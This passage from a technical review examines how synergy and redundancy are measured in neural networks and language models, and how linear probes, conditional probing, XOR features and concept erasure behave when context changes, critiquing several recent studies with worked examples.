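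We can derive this result without training. The label was independent of the feature values and was not an input to the network, so the expected loss weights each feature's squared error by its average importance. Replacing the varying importances with their averages therefore leaves the training objective unchanged. The intuition fails because features are still active when they are unimportant. If a feature for repetition and one for exclamation marks share a direction, the network can recover only their sum, so the unimportant feature adds error to its estimate of the important one.

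When the author instead set the unimportant features to zero, the networks represented all 20, and features overlapped only between the groups. Zeroing a feature requires the context to be available at the time of compression. A network that has already detected that a text is a comedy could save space by storing "repetition in a comedy" in place of "repetition", although the author did not train a network to learn this. A network can't save space this way in activations it computes before the context arrives.

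Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, make a broader claim about synergy. They argue that functions which combine their inputs synergistically generalise better, meaning that they do better on new data, and they rewrite the information bottleneck to favour such functions. For N features they define synergy as

I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(Xᵢ;Y) + I(all except Xᵢ;Y)].

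This score is the average, over features, of synergy minus redundancy between one feature and all the others. Like the co-information, it can be zero when synergy and redundancy are both large. It can also miss synergy when there is no redundancy to cancel it. For example, suppose any two of three features determine a one-bit secret Y, but no single feature gives any information about it. Then I(X;Y) is 1 bit, the same as for any pair, so the score is zero.

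To connect synergy with generalisation, Westphal and colleagues apply the same difference to a clean input X and independent noise ε. If two functions have outputs s with the same total information I(s;X,ε), the more synergistic function must have the smaller sum I(s;X) + I(s;ε). They associate a low I(s;X) with less memorising of irrelevant detail and a low I(s;ε) with less sensitivity to noise.

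A counterexample shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Let X and ε be independent fair bits, and let the correct label be X. The function s = X has no synergy and is always right, while s = X xor ε has 1 bit of synergy and is right half the time. Both have a total information of 1 bit, which Westphal and colleagues treat as a crude stand-in for equal training accuracy. For the second function, I(s;ε) is zero, yet flipping ε always flips s. The argument relies on noise that is irrelevant on average staying irrelevant once the input is known, but here I(s;ε|X) is 1 bit.

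Their test on synthetic data has the same weakness. Each input has up to ten fair bits, and a third of the time the noise sets one randomly chosen bit to 1. With ten bits, the noise changes the XOR of all the bits on 16.7% of inputs, but changes a copy of the first bit on only 1.7%. Westphal and colleagues count it in the XOR's favour that it gives no information about the noise, while the copy gives 0.033 bits. The test also involves no learning, so it can't measure generalisation.

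They use a different measure for trained networks. They trained image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers on randomly cropped and flipped pictures, then trained a second network to predict each classifier's outputs from the original pictures. They inferred more synergy between the picture and the random cropping and flipping when these predictions were worse relative to the entropy of the outputs. This synergy score had a correlation of −0.79 with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data.

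The score is meant to estimate I(s;ε|X) as a share of the total information. This conditional relevance includes unique information as well as synergy, so an output that only copied the noise would get the highest score. Memorisation could also explain the correlation, because a classifier that has memorised its training pictures has a large generalisation gap and also gives the same output for every crop of a picture, which makes its outputs easy to predict from the originals.

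The new bottleneck also rewards correct predictions, which would rule out X xor ε. But two functions that are always correct on the training data have identical outputs there, so any measure computed from those inputs and outputs gives them the same synergy and cannot show which will do better on new data.

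## Measured synergy in trained networks

Under Bertschinger's definition, a marginally sufficient summary can become incomplete only through synergy between the representation and the context. How often this happens depends partly on how much synergy trained networks contain. Researchers have tried to measure this synergy since at least 2017, first among small groups of neurons and more recently among the attention heads of language models. Their results are hard to compare because they used different sources, targets and measures.

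### Early measurements in small networks

Ehrlich and colleagues asked how many neurons one must read together, on average, to get a piece of information about the correct label. They assign each part of the decomposition the smallest number of neurons that provides it, then average these numbers, weighting each part by its share of the total information. This average, which they call representational complexity, is 1 if single neurons provide all the information and equals the number of neurons if getting any of it requires reading every neuron.

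A full decomposition is practical for at most five sources, so the networks tested had very narrow layers. One network classified MNIST handwritten digits and had three layers of five neurons, each with eight activation values. Over 20 training runs, the complexity fell during training and was lower in each of these layers than in the one before. In a second network, trained on CIFAR10's small photographs, the complexity ended close to 1. By this measure, single neurons came to provide nearly all of the label information, which favours explaining the network one unit at a time.

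The figures depend on the shared-exclusion measure. For the XOR of two bits, this measure gives a complexity of 0.585 × 1 + 0.415 × 2 = 1.415, where we would expect 2. Ehrlich and colleagues report 1.89 for two eight-level neurons and a label that depends on whether exactly one of them is high. The measure thus understates complexity only slightly when neurons use all their levels, but the gap grows if training pushes activations towards the two ends of their range.

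Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, found what looks like the opposite result, also on MNIST. Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. They trained 20 networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and computed the O-information, introduced in *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019), for groups of neurons together with the label. In each layer they searched for the groups with the highest and lowest O-information, using a Gaussian approximation for the entropies.

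The two results can both be right. The O-information does not use a target variable, so a negative score may reflect dependence among the neurons that has nothing to do with the label. The search also picks extreme groups. A layer of 20 neurons has 38,760 groups of six, and the most synergistic one is weak evidence of what a typical group is like.

Clauw and colleagues also retrained small sub-networks from their initial weights while keeping the other neurons frozen. Sub-networks of synergistic neurons lost the least accuracy. Neurons chosen for their individual mutual information with the label did about as well as neurons chosen at random. The feature-selection literature describes the same weakness in marginal scores, and here it appears in a trained network, though a very small one.

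Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, studied what makes a network more synergistic. Their networks had one or two layers of about ten neurons. They measured synergy with pairs of neurons in one layer as the sources and the whole next layer as the target, and reported it as a share of the total information. In one experiment, recurrent networks learned two decision tasks that used different input channels. Networks that alternated between the tasks during training could do both afterwards, and had more synergy than networks that learned the tasks one after the other and partly forgot the first. When both tasks used the same channel, the order of practice made no such difference.

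In another experiment, agents in a simulated arena learned to find a reward whose position depended on the XOR of two walls. Synergy rose when the rule included a third wall, but not when the agents only had to walk further. Proca and colleagues also found that removing the most synergistic neurons first from trained networks did more damage than removing the least synergistic first, especially in networks that computed XOR.

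These results fit the idea that networks become more synergistic when a task makes them combine inputs, but the choice of target makes them harder to interpret. Suppose the next layer simply preserves the values of two independent neurons with equal entropy. The minimum-mutual-information rule then counts half of their information as redundant and half as synergistic, as it does for the pair of independent bits, even though the layer doesn't combine the two values. Proca and colleagues found consistent results when they repeated their analysis with Williams and Beer's original measure, but that measure splits the information in this example the same way.

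### The synergistic core

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, extended such measurements to language models with billions of parameters. They borrowed the method from brain research, which had found mostly redundancy in sensory and motor regions and more synergy in regions that combine information. It has four steps:

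1. Give the model 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to short stories, and let it generate 100 tokens for each.
2. At every token, record the length of each attention head's output vector. Each head then has a series of 100 numbers per prompt.
3. For every pair of heads, decompose the information that their two lengths at one token give about their two lengths at the next. Information can be redundant, unique to either head or synergistic at each of the two times, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 parts. Keep the part that is synergistic at both times and the part that is redundant at both.
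4. Average each of these over all pairs that include a given head. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, attention heads in the middle layers ranked as most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as most redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern when the researchers analyzed its experts (sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens) instead of its heads. To check whether the architecture alone produced the pattern, they examined saved versions of Pythia-1B from different stages of training. The pattern was absent in the earliest versions, whose weights were still nearly random, and emerged gradually as training progressed.

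Switching off attention heads in order of synergy changed the model's next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding noise to random heads did. Adding noise to the redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

The fine-tuning experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B updated only the most synergistic half of the heads, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. After reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half gave the best MATH scores, by about 1.4 standard deviations over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half (Hedges' g, which scales the difference between group means by the spread between runs). After supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the three choices did not differ significantly. Urbina-Rodriguez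 and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, while supervised training promotes memorisation, and that memorisation could use any part of the network. They did not test this explanation separately.

The interventions show that the ranking identifies heads that matter, but not that these heads matter because of synergy. The ranking is also largely a ranking by depth, with the synergistic half of the heads concentrated in the middle layers, while a random half is spread over all layers. Separating the effects of synergy and depth would require comparing synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers.

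A second group, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), found much the same pattern in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They applied the pairwise method to five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, using ten grade-school maths problems. The middle layers again scored highest, and removing the high-scoring heads again did the most damage. But when they measured the MLPs alone, the score rose gradually towards the later intermediate layers, without the sharp peak they saw when they included attention.

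The decomposition has a more basic problem. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe their redundancy measure as Williams and Beer's original one, but Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, say the study used the minimum-mutual-information rule. Rosas co-wrote both papers. Zhang and colleagues write out the time-lagged version of that rule, so we can try it on a simple case.

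Take two heads that have nothing to do with each other. Each holds a fair bit that stays the same from one token to the next, so each predicts its own future perfectly and gives no information about the other's. The total is 2 bits. The rule assigns no persistent redundancy and *2 bits of persistent synergy*. The calculation adds and subtracts the synergy that the two present states have about four things:

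| What the two heads' present states predict | Synergy | Sign in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| both futures together | 1 bit | + |
| the first head's future | 0 bits | − |
| the second head's future | 0 bits | − |
| what the two futures share | 1 bit | + |

The first row repeats the disputed example of two independent bits. The last row arises because the present pair predicts each future equally well, and the rule compares only amounts of information. Of the other parts, four are +1 bit and four are −1 bit, so they cancel and the total stays at 2 bits.

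If the two unrelated heads predict their own futures to different degrees, the persistent synergy is twice the smaller of the two amounts. A head can therefore rank as synergistic just because the length of its output changes slowly and independently of the other heads. We could measure how much this contributes to the middle-layer pattern by comparing each head's rank with how well it predicts its own future. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by calling the two quantities "composition" and "preservation" scores and treating them as working criteria, but they use the same formula.

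### Redundancy among triples of heads

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, May 2026) reports that every triple of heads examined was redundant. The analysis treats heads as players in a cooperative game and measures what each group contributes beyond the contributions of the smaller groups within it. Under Bouchaffra's simplifications, this contribution for three heads is their interaction information, which is negative when redundancy exceeds synergy. The triples came from the first layer of GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, and from all 22 layers of TinyLlama. For each of 500 maths problems, Bouchaffra recorded which tokens each head attended to most.

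For the early layers, this agrees with the synergistic-core study. The redundant triples in TinyLlama's middle layers do not contradict that study outright, because it ranks heads against each other, and the heads it ranks as most synergistic may still have more redundancy than synergy. The evidence is weak for both the early and middle layers, because 500 examples are too few. The record of which tokens a head attended to almost always differs between problems. If all 500 records differ, the estimated entropy is ln 500 = 6.215 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for one head, two or three. The estimated mutual information between any two heads is then also 6.215 nats, and the interaction information of any three is −6.215 nats, even if the heads are unrelated.

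BERT's pairs scored about 6.215. In GPT-2, head 1 repeats itself more often, and its pairs scored about 5.4. One triple containing that head scored −5.403, as we would expect if the head's own entropy were 5.403 and everything else were at the maximum.

Bouchaffra also scored TinyLlama's heads by importance and found the most important ones in layers 8 to 16. The score adds a head's entropy to half of the information it shares with each other head in its layer. Heads that overlap more with others therefore score higher, which makes this result weak evidence for a core in the middle. The score does have some practical value. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing a random 20% raised it to about 38.

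### Decompositions with an answer as the target

Vision-language models have two natural sources, the image and the text. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) decomposed the information that image and text give about the model's own answer to multiple-choice questions. They covered 26 models and four data sets, using Bertschinger's definition and estimating the parts with neural networks. In our terms, a summary of the image is T, the text is C and the answer is Y.

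Redundancy and the information unique to the image were small throughout. Their sum, the image's marginal relevance, was therefore also small, and most of the image's conditional relevance was synergy. A search for image features that predict the answer without the question would find little. This is partly due to the test format, because when the correct option can be A, B, C or D, the image alone cannot favour a letter, however well the model understands it.

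Models with more synergy tended to be more accurate, most clearly on the first two data sets:

| Data set | Synergy and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general visual reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| POPE (false claims about images) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PMC-VQA (medical images) | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Reefknot (false claims about images) | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The figures are rank correlations across models, and all but the 0.36 are statistically significant. Xiu and colleagues think missing knowledge limits the models on the last two data sets more than a failure to combine picture and text does.

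The choice of measure matters less here than in the studies of heads, because Xiu and colleagues also report the correlation of accuracy with redundancy minus synergy, which is the same under every measure that satisfies the three equations. This correlation is −0.76 on MMBench and −0.70 on POPE, nearly as strong as for synergy itself or slightly stronger. A larger uncertainty comes from how they obtained the answers based on one source. They replaced the embeddings of the other source with random noise of the same mean and spread. This sets a context instead of leaving it unknown, and a model may respond to noise differently from how it would on average over real questions.

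They also read off provisional answers at intermediate layers. Synergy appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often dipped, and then jumped at the last layer. In the attention-head studies, the last layers were instead among the most redundant, but those studies measured how the lengths of two heads' outputs predict their own next values, not how image and text determine an answer. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low while training adjusted only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, and it rose once visual instruction training began.

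Halder and colleagues also use an answer as the target, but their sources are one step of a model's written reasoning and all the steps before it. They score a step by its redundant information minus the larger of its unique and synergistic information, with an adjustable weight on the second term. A high score marks the step as repetitive. They prove that a step which only repeats earlier content, perhaps with some irrelevant text added, has no unique or synergistic information about the answer, because it has no conditional relevance given the earlier steps.

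On a set of reasoning traces with labelled repetitions, this score was over 10 points more accurate at identifying redundant steps than methods based on text similarity or information gain. Halder and colleagues also counted the repetitive steps in whole solutions to grade-school maths problems. The rank correlation between this count and solution length was 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a longer solution has more steps that can count as repetitive.

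A step can be the most informative sentence in a solution when read alone and still add no information once the other steps have been read. This is the failure through redundancy, measured in model-written text. The decomposition describes what a reader learns from the step. Finding out whether the model needs the step to reach the same answer would require deleting it.

### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

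AI researchers often call a system emergent, or more than the sum of its parts, when it does something its components cannot do alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims need a common test. They point out that "synergy" can currently mean an interaction between attention heads in one paper and the benefit of coordination in another, with no way to compare the two. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent *only if* its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task, and they apply this test to attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with an AI.

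They describe three tests. One takes pairs of parts and asks whether their present states have any synergy about the pair's joint future. Another asks whether some system-level variable V gives information about the future that the individual parts do not. The third, which is easier to compute, checks whether

I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part now; V later)

is positive.

The result of the pairwise test can depend on which of the disputed redundancy measures is used. Two unrelated bits that never change pass under the minimum-mutual-information rule and Williams and Beer's measure, but fail under Bertschinger's definition. Riedl applied the test to groups of ten language-model agents that proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden total. The groups passed under both the minimum-mutual-information rule and Williams and Beer's measure. The unrelated bits also pass under both, so using these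 two measures could not reveal this problem.

The third test avoids the dispute by using only mutual information, but it is easy to pass. Let V be the sum of the two unchanging bits. V predicts itself perfectly, which gives 1.5 bits of information. Each bit gives 0.5 bits about V, and subtracting both contributions leaves 0.5 bits. The sum of two independent quantities would therefore meet the condition for emergence. Riedl and Rosas note that the test can also miss real synergy, because redundancy among the parts lowers the score.

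They accept that some of the properties people want from a measure are incompatible, that no measure is best for every purpose, and that any claim depends on the chosen parts, target, time scale and measure. Some object that simpler quantities would do, but they argue that these mix synergy with redundancy, so we need the vocabulary of the decomposition to interpret them.

One of their own examples suggests a safer rule. People working with an AI improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. On those questions, the AI's output alone gives almost no information about success, so its redundant and unique parts must be close to zero under any non-negative measure. Whatever it adds in combination with the person is synergy. More generally, if a source's conditional relevance exceeds its marginal relevance, there is synergy under every non-negative measure. Otherwise, whether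 there is any synergy may depend on the measure, and calling the system emergent adds little beyond the measure's name and value.

### Synergy among components and relevance in context

None of these studies measures how often a feature inside a network gains or loses relevance to the network's output as the context changes. The main reason is the choice of sources and targets:

| Study | Sources | Target |
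|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues | up to five neurons or groups of neurons | correct label |
| Clauw and colleagues | groups of neurons, with the label | none |
| Proca and colleagues | mostly pairs of neurons | next layer |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | pairs of heads or experts | the same pair at the next token |
| Bouchaffra | pairs and triples of heads | none |
| Xiu and colleagues | image and text | model's answer |
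| Halder and colleagues | a reasoning step and the earlier steps | final answer |

Two of the seven use the model's answer, but their sources are whole inputs or pieces of text, not features extracted from the activations. Two heads could have high synergy about their own next values even if each head's effect on the answer is the same in every context. Conversely, a head whose output always has the same length gives no information in the time-lagged analysis, but the direction of that output could decide the answer to a particular question.

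Ehrlich and colleagues warn that measuring synergy only between pairs of neurons can underestimate or overestimate it. If the output is the XOR of three neurons, no pair gives any information about it, and a pairwise analysis finds no synergy. If a third neuron already holds the XOR of the first two, the pair looks synergistic, although the third neuron alone carries the same bit. The average over pairs does not show which error is larger.

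A direct measurement would require choosing a feature T that an explanation relies on, an output Y and a context C that varies across realistic inputs, then estimating I(T;Y) and I(T;Y|C=c) for each common value of C. Comparing these with the same quantities for the full representation X would also reveal any gap between T and X. The calculation needs enough data in each context but no PID measure. With a yes-or-no output, a few discrete contexts and a feature sorted into ten bins, a few thousand inputs per context would keep the upward bias of the estimates below about 0.01 bits. The information in X is much harder to estimate because activation vectors almost never repeat, so in practice it has to be estimated with a trained predictor.

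## Probing activations

The usual predictor for this purpose is a probe. Its performance on new inputs estimates the marginal relevance of the activations X to some property Y, but only the part that the probe's class of functions can extract. A linear probe can predict Y no better than chance even when X determines Y completely.

### Usable information

Shannon information doesn't depend on how hard it is to extract. If we give every sentence a unique number, that number carries at least as much information about the sentence's grammar or topic as a language model's activations on it. But a linear probe would get almost nothing from the number and a lot from the activations.

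For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues measure usable information, or V-information, which counts only what a chosen family V of functions can extract. Each function f in V turns activations into probabilities for Y. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best function in the family,

H_V(Y|X) = min E[−log₂ f(Y|X)],

and the usable information is the improvement over the best prediction that ignores the activations:

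I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every function, this equals mutual information. For a linear probe, V contains only logistic regressions, and the result is usually lower.

For example, let X hold two independent fair bits, A and B, and let Y be A xor B. X gives 1 bit of Shannon information about Y. The best logistic regression predicts a probability of ½ for every input, so the usable information is zero. If a later layer writes A xor B along its own direction, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it.

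Accuracy is a cruder measure than bits. The linear rule "A or B" agrees with A xor B on three of the four inputs, so a linear classifier can predict A xor B with 75% accuracy even though logistic regression extracts no information about it.

### Conditional probing

Researchers often try to measure what a layer adds to a simpler representation by training a probe on each and subtracting the scores, but this can be misleading. For example, a layer might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run". Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe trained on the layer would score lower than a probe trained only on word identity, even though the layer encodes the part-of-speech information that word identity doesn't provide.

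In conditional probing, both probes receive the baseline. One gets the baseline and the layer joined into a single vector, and the other gets the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. With the baseline as the context C, the difference in their scores estimates

I_V(X→Y|C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C,X).

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. The baseline was the word vector, and the scores are in bits:

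| Property | Layer | By subtraction | By conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| part of speech | 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| grammatical relation | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| grammatical relation | 2 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The result from conditioning minus the result from subtraction is the information that the word vector would add to a probe that already has the layer. For part of speech, this is 0.02 bits at layer 1 and 0.04 bits at layer 2. Half of layer 2's apparent deficit is therefore information about the word itself, which the word vector already supplies.

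The same effect explains why, in the RoBERTa result mentioned earlier, only the part-of-speech information already in the word vector faded. Conditioning reduced the differences between RoBERTa's layers for grammatical relations but made no difference for names and sentiment.

By analogy with the Shannon identity, a conditional score combines unique and synergistic information, but it misses any synergy that the probe can't use. If Y is the AND of two bits, A and C, a linear probe extracts the full 0.5 bits that A adds once C is known, but it extracts nothing if Y is their XOR, with or without C as a baseline. Training a separate linear probe for each value of C solves this, because A xor C is either A or its opposite once C is fixed. An ordinary linear probe can also find the XOR if the network has already computed it.

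The result also depends on what the baseline includes. Sion tried to use a probe on a model's activations to predict where a route the model had not chosen would have led. The probe got both members of a matched pair right in 2.0% of cases, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the prompt and the observed choice. In a follow-up test, knowing which option the model chose could settle the answer by elimination, so a probe could succeed by identifying the choice, without any information about the alternative.

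### XORs of unrelated features

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tried to refute a colleague's claim that language models make the XOR of two features linearly readable even when the XOR has no obvious use, but his experiments supported the claim.

Marks used about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the same number of negated ones, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gives three features: whether the text begins with Alice, whether it contains "not", and whether the statement is true. Marks took the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, on the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. The probes for XORs of these features were all perfect or nearly perfect. It's hard to see why a model would need to represent whether a text either begins with Alice or contains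 "not", but not both.

In one control, Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, so that no linear probe could detect negation on its own. Probes could still read the XOR of negation with each of the other two features. In another control, Marks shuffled the model's weights and concluded that chance structure in a large network did not explain why the XORs were readable. Some probes in these tests scored well below 50%, probably because the data set was small. If most statements about India in the training part happen to be true, most of those left for testing are false. Marks therefore repeated the test with 10,000 texts.

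A replication with another model, using Amazon reviews instead of the city statements, was less successful. Probes were over 90% accurate for each feature but at most 75% accurate for the XOR, no better than always answering with "A or B". In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, XOR probes exceeded 75% only at the last layer. How common such XORs are probably depends on the model, the layer and the features.

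### A context that never varies in training

Readable XORs create a problem for probes. Suppose we train a probe for a feature a on data where another feature b is always false. In these data, a xor b equals a, so the probe can use the direction for either one. If we then use the probe on data where b is true, a xor b is the opposite of a, and the part of the probe's score that comes from the a xor b direction is wrong.

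We can work out how much this matters. Let the activations represent a along one direction with strength s and a xor b along a perpendicular direction with strength r, so that each moves by plus or minus its strength. If every direction has the same amount of Gaussian noise, the best linear probe weights the two directions by their strengths. With a coded as +1 or −1, its average score is

a(s² + r²) when b is false, and a(s² − r²) when b is true.

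With a noise standard deviation of 1 and a equally often true and false, the probe's accuracy is:

| Strength of a | Strength of a xor b | b false, as in training | b true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

In the last row, the probe is wrong 91% of the time when b is true, so someone who knows b can reverse its answers in those cases and be right 91% of the time. The score still contains information about a, but interpreting it requires knowing b.

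A constant feature is easy to overlook because it has no correlation with a in the training data. If b is true in half of the examples for each value of a, then a XOR b doesn't predict a on its own, and the probe gives it no weight. Balancing b this way solves the problem for one feature, but a language model may represent thousands of features that are constant in any particular training set.

Linear probes often still work after a change of topic, which they wouldn't if XORs of unrelated features were generally as strong as the features. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, although transfer from unnegated to negated statements was much worse.

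The main reply is that basic features are more salient, meaning that the activations vary more along their directions. Marks's data support this, since negation appeared along the direction of greatest variation and the Alice feature along the third greatest, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onward. The second row of the table is then more typical than the third, so the probe loses some accuracy but does not fail.

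Interference could explain both why XORs exist and why they are weak. Suppose a network writes feature a along a slightly different direction depending on feature b, perhaps because some attention heads help carry both features and have less capacity for one when the other is present. If both features are coded as ±1, the network writes a(v + bd), where v is the usual direction and d is a small shift. The second term, abd, contains the product ab, which is the XOR up to sign. The shift therefore makes the XOR weakly readable, even if the network doesn't use it.

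Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a related mechanism in small trained networks. The networks had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and learned to compute the AND of every pair using 1,000 neurons. Each input had one of two weights into each neuron, apparently assigned at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, and one weighted sum of the groups gives the AND while another gives the XOR. Using the approximate activations Newgas lists, and assuming groups of equal size, we find that reading out the XOR takes probe weights about twice as large as reading out a single input. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the single input over the XOR.

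Even an untrained network can make a property linearly readable. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through a network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. Yet the two numbers accounted for only about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's features, compared with over 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights to output them. Kutluozen and colleagues place six pretrained vision models between these extremes. They recommend also testing whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

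### Concept erasure

Researchers sometimes want to remove a concept from activations, for example so that a model screening job applications can't use gender. *LEACE* (2023) describes an exact way to do this for linear predictors. The goal is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess under any convex loss. For a yes-or-no concept, this holds exactly when the activations have the same mean in both groups. The method achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations.

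The condition concerns linear prediction with no other information. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, where the concept is true in two opposite quadrants and false in the other two. If the clusters are equally common and placed symmetrically, both groups have the same mean and the concept is linearly guarded. But a four-way linear classifier can identify the quadrant, which determines the concept. The paper proves that such leaks can occur whenever the concept is constant within regions that a multiclass linear classifier can identify.

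The paper also proves that a two-way linear classifier can't leak a guarded concept, but the proof covers only predictors that output one of two probabilities, δ or 1 − δ, and it requires the activations to be guarded against these predictors as well. The four clusters don't meet this requirement, because a single straight line can classify three of them correctly. A two-way classifier that separates one quadrant from the rest therefore reveals 0.311 bits of information about the concept, even though logistic regression extracts none from the activations.

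In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the extra variable is the label of a permitted task. In their medical example, a hospital shares processed X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, W, but doesn't want to reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, Z. W and Z are strongly associated.

Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube (Z = 1) have a collapsed lung (W = 1), compared with 20% of patients without a tube (Z = 0), and that the erased activations contain W − 0.6Z. Its mean is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for patients with a tube and also 0.2 for those without, so it passes the test. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can subtract W and calculate Z exactly from the remaining −0.6Z.

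Erasing the concept within each diagnosis as well would remove something useful. If Z makes no difference to the mean among patients with the same diagnosis, the mean depends only on W. Call it m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for those without. The overall means of the two tube groups then differ by

[P(W=1|Z=1) − P(W=1|Z=0)] (m₁ − m₀).

Linear guardedness requires this product to be zero. The first factor isn't zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, and no linear predictor can use the activations to detect a collapsed lung. He and colleagues use this argument to prove that a hospital can't erase a concept both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a usable linear signal for the task.

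The original method was tested on four vision models and 85 pairs of facial attributes in celebrity photographs. Within groups that shared a task label, probes could still detect the erased attribute in all four models. The stronger the association between the two attributes, the more the results of the ordinary and conditional tests differed. On the chest X-rays, an attacker who used only the erased activations did worse than someone who guessed from the diagnosis, so a common privacy check would have found no excess leakage. But chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

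Their version of the method removes the difference within each diagnosis but leaves whatever can be inferred from the diagnosis itself. It recovered most of the lost accuracy on the medical task while leaking little more within diagnoses than the original did. However, it requires choosing the context in advance and offers no guarantee for other contexts.

### Truth probes in new contexts

Probes for truth provide the most evidence on how well probes transfer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained linear probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated statements. At layers 4 to 10, probes that were nearly perfect on ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. AUROC is the chance that a true statement gets a higher score than a false one, so these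 probes gave the false statement the higher score in almost every pair.

This is the constant-context failure, with negation as b. Poulis and colleagues compared a general direction, which tracks truth in all statements, with an XOR of truth and negation, whose meaning reverses in negated statements. At layer 7, the XOR direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. The formula above predicts reversed answers when the XOR has more variance. The two were equal at layer 12, at about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for more variance and the probes transferred well. The basic feature is not always more salient here, and a probe's reliability in a new context depends on the layer.

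Transfer between tasks was also uneven. At layer 25, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The information was therefore linearly readable in the five-city task, but along a different direction from the one the two-city probe had learned.

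Probes often transfer better when they are trained in more contexts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 in their training domain. They transferred well among five kinds of truth but only to some tests of honesty. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one, so poor transfer from one domain doesn't show that a general direction is missing. Similarly, in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), probes trained to read numbers from ordinary text also worked on synthetic mathematical text, but probes trained on the mathematical text did not work on ordinary text.

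Probes trained on narrow data can also generalize. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found the opposite pattern on seven data sets, where truth directions were nearly perpendicular from task to task and training on a mixture did not fix the problem. The results may differ partly because the probes targeted different properties. Poulis and colleagues group the second study with work on whether a model's own answers are correct, which may not be the same property as whether a statement in the prompt is true.

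Context can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two example questions with reversed answers, false answers scored higher than true ones along this direction. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

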